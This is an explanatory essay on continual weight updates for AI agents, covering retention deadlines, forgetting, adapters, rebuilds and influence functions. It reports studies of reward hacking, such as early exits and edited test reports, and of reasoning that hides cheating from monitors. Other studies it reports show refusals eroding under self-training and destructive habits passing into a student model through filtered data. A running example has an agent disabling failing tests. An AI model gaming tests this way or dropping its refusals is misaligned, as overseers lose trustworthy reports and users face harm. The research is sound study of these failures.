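Later training can make a fact easier to extract even when the training is unrelated to it. Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, studied email addresses from Enron, whose staff emails a US federal regulator made public. They asked three models for the email addresses of 200 people whose addresses did not follow any simple pattern based on their names. They also invented 100 people with made-up addresses to measure how often the models were guessing. Then they trained the models by reinforcement learning on 1,052 questions about obscure facts, such as a little-known person's birthday. None of the questions contained an email address or other private data.

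| Model | Addresses recovered before | Addresses recovered after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 5.0% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15.5% | 37.0% |

The models never produced an address for an invented person, so they were recalling real addresses. DeepSeek refused exactly as often as before, and scores on a general knowledge test stayed about the same, so a developer's usual pre-release checks would have missed the change. The "after" figures come from the point in training when recall was highest, and Zhang and Mireshghallah tested only one kind of private data from one source. Still, if the company asked its model for the customer's address on 30 June and got nothing, the model could become able to produce it after a July update on unrelated tasks. If a model changes every five hours, as Cursor's does, a test that found no address would soon be out of date.

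The company could also make the opposite mistake and blame an update for a fact the model had already learned. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) distinguishes between text a model learns during fine-tuning and text it learned earlier but reproduces after fine-tuning. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned ChatGPT through its public interface and then extracted pieces of *New York Times* articles that it had learned in its original training. If the customer's address had once appeared on a public website, the model could reveal it after Thursday's training without having learned it from Monday's episode.

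### Comparing the model before and after an update

A company that kept the checkpoint from before an update can look for the update's traces directly. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran a model and its fine-tuned version on the same 10,000 web texts, which had nothing to do with the fine-tuning. They recorded activations, the numbers that a layer passes on to the next, from the middle layer at the first five tokens of each text. At each of those positions they computed

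*δ* = average of (activation after fine-tuning − activation before)

Even on unrelated text, *δ* was not close to zero and pointed to the subject of the fine-tuning, so fine-tuning had affected more than the model's handling of that subject. One tool translates *δ* into the words that the model associates with it, and for a model fine-tuned on false facts about baking cakes, the top word was "Culinary". Minder and colleagues also added a scaled copy of *δ* to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered ordinary requests. With *δ* added, a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice answered a request for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist by writing about tripling the risk and buying high-growth stocks.

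To test how much activation differences reveal about training, researchers had an agent running on GPT-5 work out what 33 fine-tuned models had learned, without seeing the training data. With the activation differences and up to five questions to each model, the agent identified the general aim in 91% of cases. An agent that could only chat with the models did so in 39%, even with 50 questions. The agent with the differences also got most of the details right for 30% of the models, compared with 1% for the chat-only agent.

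The trace seems to come from training data that is all alike. If every example is about cakes, the model can predict the examples better by favoring cakes all the time, including when it reads something else. When Minder and colleagues replaced that part of the activations with the original model's, all three models they tried got worse at predicting the fine-tuning data, and two got better at predicting ordinary text.

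Adding one unrelated text for every ten training texts weakened the trace considerably, and with equal amounts the agents could no longer reliably identify the aim. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. The method would therefore reveal little about an update to a shared model like Cursor's. It suits a narrow, unplanned update, as when Irregular's agent fine-tuned its own model on an invented query language. The company could learn roughly what such an update was about even after the agent's trajectory had been deleted under the 30-day rule, but it probably couldn't recover an address that appeared once.

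### Facts that no single record contains

A model can learn a fact that none of its training examples states. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances between known cities and five places with code names. One example gave the distance between "City 50337" and Sydney as 16,900 km. Training included about 5,000 examples for each place. Every known city was at least 2,000 km from the hidden one, so no single example gave away the answer. Afterwards, the model could identify City 50337 as Paris and name its country and what people eat there.

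In other tests, models trained only on the results of single coin flips could say which way a coin was biased, and models trained on a function's inputs and outputs could write out its definition. GPT-3.5 did worse when given up to 200 of the same examples in its input than when trained on them. The models' inferences were unreliable, though, and they failed to learn some of the functions. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task both attempted, which suggests today's much stronger models would do better still.

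This weakens the limit that worked simply for notes. Even if the company removed every address from its trajectories before training, the trajectories might still mention how long deliveries to the customer took from various depots, or which regional power cut interrupted a video call. Three episodes would be too few for the kind of inference that Treutlein and colleagues found, which took thousands of examples, but a customer who deals with the agent every day for years would supply more.

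The same ability could help the company detect Tuesday's habit. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes later work in which models inferred the behaviour their training was teaching them and could describe it when asked. The company could ask its model what it does when a test keeps failing. This check takes very little effort, but a reassuring answer would be weak evidence because the inference is so unreliable.

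### What self-training does to safety habits

Developers deliberately train models to refuse harmful requests, so refusal is a habit they have put into the weights. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested whether this habit survives when models and agents train on their own work. They compared models from three published self-training systems with the versions each started from.

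In Absolute-Zero, one model alternates between writing coding problems and solving them, and a Python program checks the answers. Its creators had trained four Qwen2.5 models this way, a general and a coding version at both 7 and 14 billion weights. Shao and colleagues gave each model harmful requests before and after this training. HarmBench has 400 such requests, HEx-PHI 300 and SALAD-Bench more than 21,000. They tested only the coding versions on RedCode-Gen, which has 160 requests for malicious software. The first three columns give the share of safe answers and the last gives the share of refusals.

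| Model | HarmBench | HEx-PHI | SALAD-Bench | RedCode-Gen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General, 7B | 64.0% → 59.5% | 59.0% → 56.3% | 75.4% → 69.2% | – |
| General, 14B | 64.8% → 57.0% | 70.3% → 58.7% | 78.2% → 70.8% | – |
| Coding, 7B | 70.5% → 63.5% | 70.0% → 59.3% | 82.1% → 72.7% | 31.3% → 0.6% |
| Coding, 14B | 66.5% → 60.8% | 55.3% → 45.0% | 73.4% → 67.7% | 32.5% → 5.0% |

All fourteen comparisons showed a drop, and most of the drops were moderate. On HarmBench they amount to between 18 and 31 more unsafe answers out of 400, and a single drop of that size could be partly chance. The drop on malware requests was much larger, with the smaller coding model going from refusing 50 of the 160 requests to refusing one. The model did not necessarily produce working malware in those cases, because the grader counted only clear refusals, so a useless attempt also lowered the rate.

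AgentGen trains an agent on planning tasks in environments that a language model invented. Its 70-billion-weight Llama model also became less safe on Agent-SafetyBench, a set of 2,000 agent tasks.

SEAgent is an agent of about 7 billion weights that operates a computer through its screen and trains mostly on tasks it recently failed. Shao and colleagues gave it 140 risky tasks from a benchmark called RiOSWorld. It carried out 39.5% of them unsafely before self-training and 55.3% after. The rate rose from 18.2% to 71.4% on phishing websites and fell from 44.4% to 12.5% on CAPTCHA tasks, though these figures are rough because there were only about fourteen tasks of each kind. The agent had also lost its habit of refusing harmful instructions. When a user wanted to startle viewers by putting a horrific picture into an ordinary video, the trained agent opened an image editor and began the task.

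Shao and colleagues ran Absolute-Zero themselves on the two 7-billion-weight models for 200 training steps, repeating HarmBench every ten steps to see how the change builds up. The share of safe answers fell gradually over the whole run. The models' practice problems contained nothing openly harmful, and no single step stood out as the cause, so, as with Composer's habits, a company would have no single episode to delete.

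Shao and colleagues also tried to repair the damage with a short round of safety training at the end. This raised the general 7-billion-weight model's HarmBench score from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original 64.0%.

### Text memory also erodes safety

Shao and colleagues found an even larger fall in refusals in an agent whose weights never changed. SE-Agent, a coding agent unrelated to SEAgent, ran on a 480-billion-weight Qwen model and spent three rounds fixing real software bugs. After each round it wrote down strategies that had worked. With these notes in its input, it refused 54.4% of RedCode-Gen's requests for malware, compared with 99.4% without them. The share of requests that succeeded in getting malware rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

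A simulated customer service agent changed more suddenly. It behaved steadily for more than 50 rounds, but by round 60 its rate of unsafe decisions had jumped. According to the logs, this happened because the agent had granted an unreasonable refund between rounds 50 and 60, received a high rating, and from then on treated refunds as the way to get good ratings.

Das, Viswanathan and colleagues (2026) point out in *SEABench* that comparing average scores before and after updates, as Shao and colleagues did, can't show which update caused a failure or rule out chance. Their benchmark runs each agent alongside a copy that can't update itself. The agents could rewrite their instructions, memory procedures or tools, but not their weights. The self-updating agents completed more tasks than the copies in all but one comparison, but they also committed safety failures that the copies did not. Because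 the benchmark searches for task sequences that end in failure, its results don't measure how often an ordinary user would encounter one.

So memories stored as text can be dangerous too, and they differ from weights in how easily an operator can undo a change, not in the size of the effect. Deleting SE-Agent's notes restores exactly the agent it was before, and the refund in the customer service agent's memory is one entry that someone can delete. When Shao and colleagues added a sentence to the prompt telling SE-Agent to treat its memories as references and decide for itself, refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%.

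### Habits in data that looks harmless

Suppose the company notices Tuesday's habit and, before the next round of training, removes every trajectory in which the agent disabled a test. The remaining trajectories still come from an agent with the habit. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues found that training on such data can pass on a trait, an effect they called subliminal learning. They had a model with a particular preference, such as a love of cats, generate unrelated data, such as lists of numbers. A second model trained on the lists acquired the preference, mainly when both had started from the same base model. An agent trained on its own trajectories always shares a base model with the agent that produced them.

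Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested whether habits of action transfer in the same way. They fine-tuned a small Llama model, the teacher, on 150 tasks until it nearly always deleted things when it could. The teacher then produced 400 trajectories on harmless tasks, such as listing the files in a directory. The researchers discarded every trajectory containing "delete", "remove", "purge" or any of about twenty similar words, and trained a fresh copy of the original model, the student, on the rest.

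They then gave the student 100 tasks that it could complete either by destroying something or by taking a milder step, such as archiving a file. The student chose destruction first in 35.5% of trials, compared with 1.2% for the original model. In a longer test, where the agents' actions took effect and they could inspect the environment before acting, 33.9% of the student's episodes ended with something irreversibly destroyed, compared with 6.4% of the original model's. Adding a language-model check of each trajectory did not stop the transfer.

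Part of this effect comes from copying a teacher in general. A student whose teacher had learned to choose reversible actions, on the same tasks and in the same format, also became somewhat more destructive in the one-step test. That increase disappeared when the agents could investigate first, but the effect of the deletion habit remained. Results also varied between training runs, from 8.8% to 59.8% for the main setup. The filter removed so many trajectories that the students in the three runs learned from only 64, 245 and 127.

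The teacher's habit was also far stronger than the bias that one rewarded episode, such as Tuesday's shortcut, is likely to leave, and nobody has measured how weak a bias can be and still be passed on. But the experiment does undermine the idea that deleting the bad trajectories cleans the training data. The weekly summaries had a similar problem, with the address returning each time under a new date, but here no text carries the habit from one week to the next, so a search can't find it.

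### From one shortcut to others

Tuesday's disabled test is a small case of reward hacking, which means earning the reward without doing the task. In November 2025, Anthropic researchers led by MacDiarmid reported that models that learned to reward hack during Anthropic's own coding training became misaligned more broadly, misbehaving in tests unrelated to code. If this holds generally, the company should worry about a broader habit than disabling tests.

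Researchers outside Anthropic couldn't check the result directly because they lacked its models and training environments. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment with four open models at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems. They trained the models on hard programming problems with three loopholes. A program could, for example, exit with a success code before the tests ran, or change the test report to read "passed". For some models, a prompt described the loopholes and said not to use them. Others were trained on about 70,000 invented articles and blog posts describing the loopholes before the reinforcement learning began.

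The cheating was easy to reproduce. With the prompt, all four models learned to cheat under most settings, despite the instruction. With the invented documents, only the two Olmo models did. The wider misbehaviour was much less consistent. In the four Olmo runs with documents, the rate of misaligned answers averaged between 5.7% and 12.8% across the tests. Most of that came from one test, Frame Colleague, where the rate ranged from 15% to 65%. On several others it stayed below 10%. One of the most misaligned models was not clearly more misaligned than a copy trained the same way with the loopholes closed.

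Cheating therefore spreads to unrelated misbehaviour in some models but not in others, and Golechha and colleagues have not established why.

In some runs, they also added a penalty for moving too far from the starting model, a common way to keep training stable. These models still cheated, but more often wrote reasoning that described an honest attempt at the problem. Das and colleagues had found that reading an agent's reasoning effectively caught unsafe behaviour after text updates, with few false alarms. But an update to the weights can change the reasoning along with the behaviour, so a monitor that reads the reasoning may miss a habit that came from training.

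### Protecting earlier habits during training

Training a model on new tasks makes it worse at old ones. One standard remedy penalises changes to the weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Another, called replay, mixes stored examples from earlier training into each new round. Researchers designed both methods to protect skills, and protecting a model's refusals is a separate problem. Replay also conflicts with a retention rule, since it needs the old records that the rule would delete.

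Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, looked instead at which new examples do the damage. For each example *i* they computed

*G*ᵢ = size of the change to the weights that example *i* calls for

This value is large when the recorded answer differs sharply from what the model would have said. The researchers picked 3,000 examples in different ways from a set of 15,000 harmless instructions and answers, and fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each selection. They then measured how often each copy complied with harmful requests.

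| Examples used for training | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Largest *G* | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Middling *G* | 5.8% | 4.9% |

The examples with the largest *G* often had very short answers, such as a single category name, where the model would normally have written a paragraph. Nothing in them was unsafe. Bach and colleagues think such examples push the model back towards its state before safety training, and they found that its outputs did move in that direction.

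Their method applies this during training. For each batch, the program drops examples with an unusually high or low error, computes *G* for the rest, and trains on the 20% of the batch closest to the median *G*. They tried it on a smaller Qwen model that learned four tasks in a row. Harmful requests then got through 6.0% of the time, compared with 16.6% after ordinary fine-tuning and 11.8% after training on a random 20% of each batch. Training on the examples with the smallest *G* was safer still but lowered performance on the new tasks by 0.8 to 1.9 points.

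This improvement needs no extra safety data and no old records. The tests used instructions and separate tasks rather than an agent's own trajectories, so it is unknown whether the improvement would have slowed the drift that Shao and colleagues saw. The tests also mainly measured whether models refused harmful requests, along with truthfulness and common sense. An agent can disable a failing payment test without any harmful request, so the company would still have to count how often its agent does this.

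## Making a weight update expire

A note stored in a database is gone when its row is deleted. For a weight update, "gone after 30 days" could mean that the company has reversed the update, that the model no longer produces what it learned from it, or that the weights have the values they would have had if the company had never trained on the episode. Once later updates have built on the first one, a model can meet one of these conditions and fail the others.

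### A model with one weight

Suppose a model has a single weight that starts at 0. Each episode has a target, and training moves the weight halfway to that target. Monday's target is 4, Tuesday's is 0 and Wednesday's is 2.

| | Start | After Monday | After Tuesday | After Wednesday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training on all three episodes | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Training without Monday's | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

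Monday's training raised the weight by 2, but Tuesday's and Wednesday's training each halved what was left of that change, so only 0.5 remains. When Monday's episode expires, subtracting 0.5 gives 1, the value the weight would have had without Monday's training. Subtracting the full 2 would give −0.5, which is below all three targets and which no training on these episodes could have produced.

If training moves the weight by a share *s* of the distance instead of half, the part of a change that remains after *k* further steps is

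(1 − *s*)^*k*

With *s* = 0.01, about 37% of Monday's change remains after 100 steps and 5% after 300. A company with this model could calculate how much is left on any date and remove exactly that amount.

The formula works because every later step moves the same weight the same fraction of the way towards a target that doesn't depend on earlier steps. None of these conditions holds in a large model. A batch of training text mainly changes the weights that matter for that text. If the example had a second weight, and Tuesday's and Wednesday's episodes changed only that one, Monday's change would stay at 2 however long training on those episodes went on. Real updates partly overlap, and the overlap changes with every step. An agent's later episodes also depend on what it has already learned. If Tuesday's training leads it to disable another test on Friday, training on Friday's episode will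 push the weights in the same direction again.

Without a formula, finding out what remains of an episode requires training the model twice, once with the episode and once without it. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) did this for thousands of documents at once in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated a 50-billion-token training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an open model with about one billion weights, and swapped test documents into the data at known points. For the model without those documents, they used the developers' own run, whose data was otherwise the same. Documents inserted in the first 4,000 of the 23,852 updates kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of the stage. The usual training that followed, which teaches a model to chat and follow instructions, left 89% of the average effect in place. How quickly an update fades can therefore depend on the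 kind of training that follows it.

Those are averages. When the test judged documents one at a time, even with the matching model for comparison, it caught only 3.8% of the inserted ones if allowed to wrongly flag 1% of the others. The company could not use it to confirm that a single episode had expired.

### Forgetting without a schedule

If the company does nothing on 1 July, the address will fade only as far as later training happens to overwrite it. Researchers call severe overwriting catastrophic forgetting, in which training on something new sharply reduces what a model could do before. McCloskey and Cohen described it in neural networks in 1989.

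Earlier studies often found that language models forgot a lot when they were trained further. One study, cited by Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, reported a drop of about 10% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge. Harmon and colleagues tested almost 30 combinations of models and training methods in common use. They counted the questions that a model answered correctly before training and wrongly after it, correcting for lucky guesses. Most of the forgetting was low to moderate, with larger losses on questions about culture and general knowledge. Bigger models tended to forget less, so a company that relied on forgetting to enforce its retention rule would find it less effective as its models grew.

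A memory's half-life in the weights also isn't a fixed length of time. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ForgetBench*, measure it as the number of later edits to the weights after which the model's accuracy on the memory has halved. An agent that trains every five hours could reach that number in days, and one that stops training never would. Some of the curves they plotted fell with age, while others stayed level or went up and down.

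Whether a model retains a fact depends more on the format of later updates than on how the company trained on the fact itself. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, taught a Qwen3 model twenty invented facts one at a time, merging each update into the weights before starting the next. When they taught every fact by repeating one statement, the model ended up answering 1% of questions about the earlier facts correctly. When they used 24 varied examples for each fact, it answered 46% correctly. They then changed the training format for an early fact and for ten later ones separately. Varied examples for the later facts raised accuracy on the early fact by about 38 percentage points, while varied examples for the early fact itself made no clear difference. So whether the model retains the address might depend on how the company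 formats its training data in the second half of June.

The model may also keep a fact that it no longer answers questions about. In 54 cases where O'Neill and colleagues' model failed every question about a fact, it still gave the fact's statement a raised probability, and the median case kept 69% of the original increase. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) describes networks that had stopped producing certain rules but relearned most of them much faster than an untrained network could. That advantage disappeared only after much longer fine-tuning.

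A model sometimes recovers a forgotten fact without being taught it again. In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026), Palit, Draye and colleagues trained a small model on invented biographies in two groups, then fine-tuned it on new people whose details resembled only the second group's. Recall of the first group collapsed, partly recovered while training continued on the new people alone, and later declined for good. Early in the fine-tuning, all the model's internal signals had shifted in one common direction, which favoured the kind of answers in the new data, but the model still stored the old facts. Once it had learned the new people individually, further training removed this shift. Palit and colleagues also undid much of the loss in an ordinary pretrained model by removing a single direction from each weight update.

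If the company tested for the address on 1 July and got no answer, it might have tested during such a collapse. Further training on unrelated material could make the address retrievable again, as happened with the Enron email addresses.

### Replay works against expiry

Most research on continual learning tries to prevent forgetting. The survey *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) calls replaying old examples the most direct remedy.

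Further training can erase much of an earlier weight update if the earlier data isn't replayed. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, trained a model on six sets of facts, one after another. By the end, the model had kept 19.3% of what it first learned from the first set. When they mixed samples of the earlier sets into each new round, it kept 84.8%.

Besides requiring old records to be kept, replay complicates a retention rule by putting the same record into several updates. Suppose the company trains every Thursday in June and replays some of Monday's episode each time. The address then goes into four updates, on 4, 11, 18 and 25 June, and the last is only six days old on 1 July. Expiring the 4 June update would leave the other three. The episode would have to keep its end date in every round that reused it, much as the address in the agent's weekly summaries needed its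 original date.

### Adapters with an end date

The company could avoid mixing episodes by training a separate adapter for each day, always starting from the unchanged base model. It could then delete each adapter after 30 days. In the one-weight example, training separately from 0 gives changes of 2, 0 and 1. Deleting Monday's change leaves 1, which is exactly right, and the result would still be right after any number of later episodes.

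The drawback is that the three adapters sum to 3 when all are attached, well above the 1.5 that training in sequence produced and above both Tuesday's and Wednesday's targets, because each was trained without the others. Training each new adapter with the earlier ones attached would fix the overshoot, but it would bring back the original problem, since Wednesday's adapter would then contain a correction for Monday's. Once an adapter is merged into the base weights, it can no longer simply be detached.

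In *Engram Injection*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) tested deletion in a memory made of small, separate units, where the system chooses which units to use based on the question. Removing the units for one set of invented facts cut recall of that set from 98% to 1%, while recall of the remaining facts stayed at 97%. In a more complicated version, removing units changed accuracy on the remaining facts by up to 4.4 percentage points.

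They also tried to have the model apply the dates itself. They gave it the current time as a set of numbers and trained adapters on facts that changed, such as a user preferring Boston and later Seattle. They then asked about each fact before and after its change, at an age excluded from training. The adapters got none of the 62 pairs right. The same base model got 59 right with the full dated history in its input, and all 62 with four dated records retrieved by a search. On this evidence, the harness or a scheduled job should enforce the end date, since either can read a date and delete a file.

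Another design makes the weights themselves shrink with time. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh (2026), in *Some Memories Must Fade*, store a user's facts in an adapter whose *B* table has 32 columns. Each kind of fact gets two of the columns, and each column has its own lifetime *τ*, which a small control network chooses from five values between 25 and 20,000 days. As time passes, the program multiplies each column by

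e^(−days / *τ*)

With a lifetime of 25 days, about 30% of a column is left after 30 days. In a simple test with a lifetime of 1,000 days, recall at 10, 100 and 300 days matched the formula to within measurement noise. In this case, the one-weight calculation carries over to a language model as long as nothing else trains those columns.

With only 32 columns, facts usually share one, and a later fact replaces the column's lifetime. The customer's address could start with a lifetime of 25 days, then get one of 20,000 days when the agent stores the customer's profession in the same column. At that rate, the column's weights would take 38 years to shrink by half. Vijayvargiya and Lokesh often saw the opposite, where lasting facts faded early because a short-lived one had taken over their column.

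Expiry in this system also depends on a second adapter, trained to answer "Unknown" when the trace of a fact is weak. The weak trace is still in the file, and anyone with the file could train another adapter to read it. On simulated user histories, the full system answered "Unknown" to only 35% of questions about the shortest-lived facts after those facts had expired, while two standard continual-learning methods almost never did. A text store with a trained manager answered "Unknown" to 83% of these questions, but it answered only 40% of questions about such facts while they were still valid, compared with 83% for the adapter.

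### Updates inside the rounding error

Liu and colleagues' In-Cell Learning, published in August 2026 and revised in September, makes an update removable in a different way. Developers often release models in a compressed form that stores each weight as one of 16 codes, with a scale shared by a block of weights. Rounding a weight to its code discards its exact position, so around each stored value lies a gap, or cell, in which every number rounds back to the same code. Liu and colleagues train only the position inside that cell:

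weight in use = stored value + room × tanh(*x*)

Here *x* is the number that training sets, through two thin tables like those of a LoRA, and "room" is the distance from the stored value to the nearer wall of the cell. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, training can't push a weight out of its cell. The update is a separate file, and deleting it restores the released model exactly. Anyone can check this by rounding the updated weights and comparing the codes. All this is useful to a company whose safety tests and certificates refer to one particular file, even if the company has no retention rule.

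On published versions of Qwen3 and Gemma models, the method wrote 83–99% of a collection of real facts into the cells. Afterward, scores on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most likely continuation of a passage, fell by 2.5 to 7.1 points across five model sizes, while scores on a set of hard science questions rose at every size.

Several updates in a row are harder to manage. Liu and colleagues trained a model on four sets of 500 invented facts without replay.

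| After training on | Recall of set 1 | Recall of the newest set |
|---|---|---|
| Set 1 | 50.9% | 50.9% |
| Set 2 | 33.5% | 42.7% |
| Set 3 | 19.9% | 35.8% |
| Set 4 | 15.7% | 29.7% |

Each update left about 82% of the room for the next, so the model learned less every time. The shipped file stayed intact throughout. But exact removal works only for the whole accumulated change, or for the latest update if the operator kept the positions from before it. Set 2 started from the positions that set 1 left, so removing set 1 alone runs into the same problem as subtracting 2 from 1.5.

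When the room runs low, the operator can restore it by rounding the updated weights again and issuing a new file. In Liu and colleagues' tests, this changed between 1.1% and 34.6% of the codes. Deleting updates can then no longer remove anything learned before the new file, because it only restores that file. If the company did this on 15 June, the address could become part of its released model, and only the older file would be free of it.

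### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

In the one-weight example, restoring the checkpoint from before Monday's training sets the weight to 0, which discards Tuesday's and Wednesday's updates along with Monday's. If the company had trained every evening through June, restoring the checkpoint on 1 July would discard 29 days of episodes that hadn't yet expired. The agent could then learn for another 30 days before the next restore, so the rule would wipe its memory about once a month. TMEM wipes it after every task, which may be good enough for an agent whose tasks don't depend on one another.

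The company's other checkpoints need end dates too. Every copy it saved between Monday's training and 1 July holds the address, including backups and copies on customers' machines. If an engineer restores one in August to fix an unrelated fault, the address returns with it.

### Drifting back towards the base

Instead of jumping back, the company could move the weights a little way towards the base model every night:

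new weight = base weight + 0.9 × (current weight − base weight)

After 30 nights, a change that no later training touched would be about 4% of its original size. The rule needs no list of episodes and no stored text, which makes it attractive for a shared model. But it weakens everything at the same rate, whether that is Monday's address or Wednesday's build order, and a lesson from yesterday has already lost a tenth of its size.

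The distance between an updated model's weights and the base model's is a poor guide to how much of the update the model remembers. In *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Forgetting-aware Pruning*, Huang, Cheng and Wang (2025) fine-tuned models on new tasks and then reset some of the changed weights to their original values. The models regained nearly all the general ability they had lost and kept 99.67% of their accuracy on the new tasks. Huang and colleagues chose which weights to reset with this result in mind, so pulling all the weights evenly back toward their original values would probably remove more of what the models had learned.

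A single rate for everything also worked badly in Vijayvargiya and Lokesh's adapter. In a version with ideal placement of facts in columns, giving every column the same lifetime cut the share of expired short-lived facts that the system correctly treated as unknown from 58% to 9%. And the agent keeps training while its weights drift back. If it disables a test every week, each new episode strengthens the habit again, and the nightly pull never erases it.

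### Rebuilding from a dated base

A rebuild takes a checkpoint saved before any of the agent's episodes and trains it on the episodes that have not expired. Once Monday's episode has expired, the one-weight model starts at 0, stays there when it moves halfway to 0, then moves halfway to 2 and ends at 1. This is the correct value under the strictest meaning of "gone", and the rebuild reaches it without an estimate of how much of Monday's change was left.

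If the company rebuilds every Saturday, the new weights serve for a week, so an episode that is 29 days old on Saturday would pass the 30-day limit by Monday. To stay within the limit, each rebuild can use only episodes up to 23 days old. The rebuild on Saturday 27 June would therefore use episodes from 4 June onward, leaving out the address from Monday 1 June four days before the limit required it.

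Training on everything together can also produce a better memory than a series of updates. When Liu and colleagues trained a model on all 3,000 facts at once, it recalled 61.2%. When they split the same facts into six sets and trained on them one after another, with replay, it recalled 31.0%.

A weekly rebuild would take little compute for a small adapter trained on one user's sessions. For a shared model, each rebuild could mean repeating a month of training, and Cursor's method for Tab could not simply reuse last month's sessions, because older versions of the model produced them. Rebuilding also requires keeping every unexpired trajectory in full, including text the company might have preferred to delete right after training.

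Starting from a clean base doesn't remove every influence of the expired episodes. The trajectories from 5 to 27 June came from an agent that had already learned from Tuesday's shortcut, so they could pass the habit into the new weights, as happened with the deletion habit in Dang and colleagues' tests.

The rebuild of 27 June also leaves out Wednesday's episode, so the agent loses the build order six days before its expiry date. If the agent has built the same project since 4 June, it relearns the order from the newer trajectories. If the project comes up only every few months, its builds start failing again. If the build order were stored in a note, the company could keep it by changing one date. With a weight update, the company would have to keep Wednesday's whole trajectory past its retention limit, including whatever else the agent's tools returned that day.

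## Tracing a behaviour back to an episode

When Monday's episode expires on 1 July, the company needs to know which checkpoints, notes and files it has affected. With good records, it can find them by following links forward from the episode. If an engineer notices in August that the agent disables failing tests, the company has to work backward to the episodes that taught it to do so. This is much harder, because it means estimating how the model would have behaved without particular episodes.

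### Following a message forward

Ohrimenko's system for chatbot histories, DeLLM, follows links forward. It chooses which earlier messages go into the model's input for each reply, and it records the choice. Write context(*r*) for the messages in the input when the model wrote reply *r*. A message taints every reply that depends on it, directly or through other replies. The dependence set of a message *m* is the message plus everything it taints:

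Dep(*m*) = {*m*} together with Dep(*r*) for every reply *r* that has *m* in context(*r*)

In Ohrimenko's example, a user says in message 1 that they live in Paris, and the chatbot confirms it in message 2. They continue alternating through message 8.

| Reply | Messages in its context |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 4 | 1, 3 |
| 6 | 5 |
| 8 | 1, 7 |

Dep(1) is therefore messages 1, 2, 4 and 8. DeLLM deletes those four and keeps the rest. Deleting only messages 1 and 2 would not be enough, because a reader could work out the city from messages 4 and 8. Shortening the input doesn't solve the problem either. When the model saw only the latest five messages, message 8 still revealed the location, because message 4 was still in the input even though message 1 had dropped out.

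Ohrimenko tested deletion on 100 invented people, each with a list of personal facts. With one of the two language models used, DeLLM answered every question correctly before deletion. After a request to delete a fact, it answered 2.5% of the questions about that fact correctly, close to the 1% that the same model scored with no memory. A chatbot that kept its whole history and was asked to forget the fact still answered 96% correctly. On 20 of the invented people, deleting messages that resembled the request in meaning matched DeLLM only when it removed so many messages that accuracy on the other facts fell to 25.8%.

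DeLLM keeps dependence sets small by giving the model at most five earlier messages, the ones closest in meaning to the user's question. Many chatbots instead always include the latest exchange, which makes each reply depend on the one before it, so deleting a message would mean deleting everything after it.

### The same definition applied to weights

Training on an episode has the same effect as putting it into the context of everything the model writes afterwards. After the company's training on Thursday 4 June, Monday's episode taints every reply, note and line of code the agent produces, including work for customers who have nothing to do with the bug report. It also taints every later checkpoint that starts from Thursday's, the agent's new episodes, and any rebuild that trains on those episodes.

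If a new version comes out every five hours, as at Cursor, 144 checkpoints and every session they served depend on an episode from 30 days ago. Deleting this whole dependence set, as DeLLM does, would mean discarding a month of versions and all the work done with them. Separate adapters would limit the loss, because an episode would affect only the sessions that had its adapter attached.

The definition covers everything an episode might have influenced, however slightly. Ohrimenko suggests relaxing it to keep replies on which the deleted message had little effect. To do the same for weights, the company would have to measure how much one episode changed the model's behaviour.

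### Estimating what an episode caused

Training data attribution estimates how a model would behave if its developer had left out particular training examples. The direct way to find out is to retrain the model without them. *LoRIF* (2026) did this for 50 examples in a small training set. Because training results vary by chance, it repeated the comparison with 50 random seeds, which took 2,550 runs.

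Influence functions estimate the answer without retraining. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give the standard formula:

influence of *z* on *q* = *g*_q · *H*⁻¹*g*_z

Here *z* is a training episode and *q* is a piece of behaviour, such as a transcript in which the agent disables a test. The list *g*_z holds the slope of the model's error on *z* with respect to each weight at the end of training, and *g*_q is the same list for *q*. The Hessian, *H*, is a table of how fast each slope changes as each weight moves, averaged over the training data. Dividing *H*⁻¹*g*_z by the number of episodes estimates how far the weights would move if training left out *z*. Multiplying by *g*_q estimates the resulting change in the error on *q*. A positive result means that the model would be less likely to produce *q* without *z*, so *z* encouraged the behaviour.

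The one-weight model shows how the estimate can go wrong. Leaving out Monday's episode changes the final weight from 1.5 to 1, a difference of −0.5. If the error on an episode is half the squared distance from its target, the slope of Monday's error at 1.5 is 1.5 − 4 = −2.5, and *H* is 1. With three episodes, the formula predicts a change of −2.5 / 3, or about −0.83. The formula assumes that training minimised the average error, which here would put the weight at 2, but developers rarely train language models that far.

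*H* is also very large, with a row and a column for every weight. Even for TMEM's adapter, which has about 528,000 weights, it would have about 279 billion entries, so practical methods use approximations.
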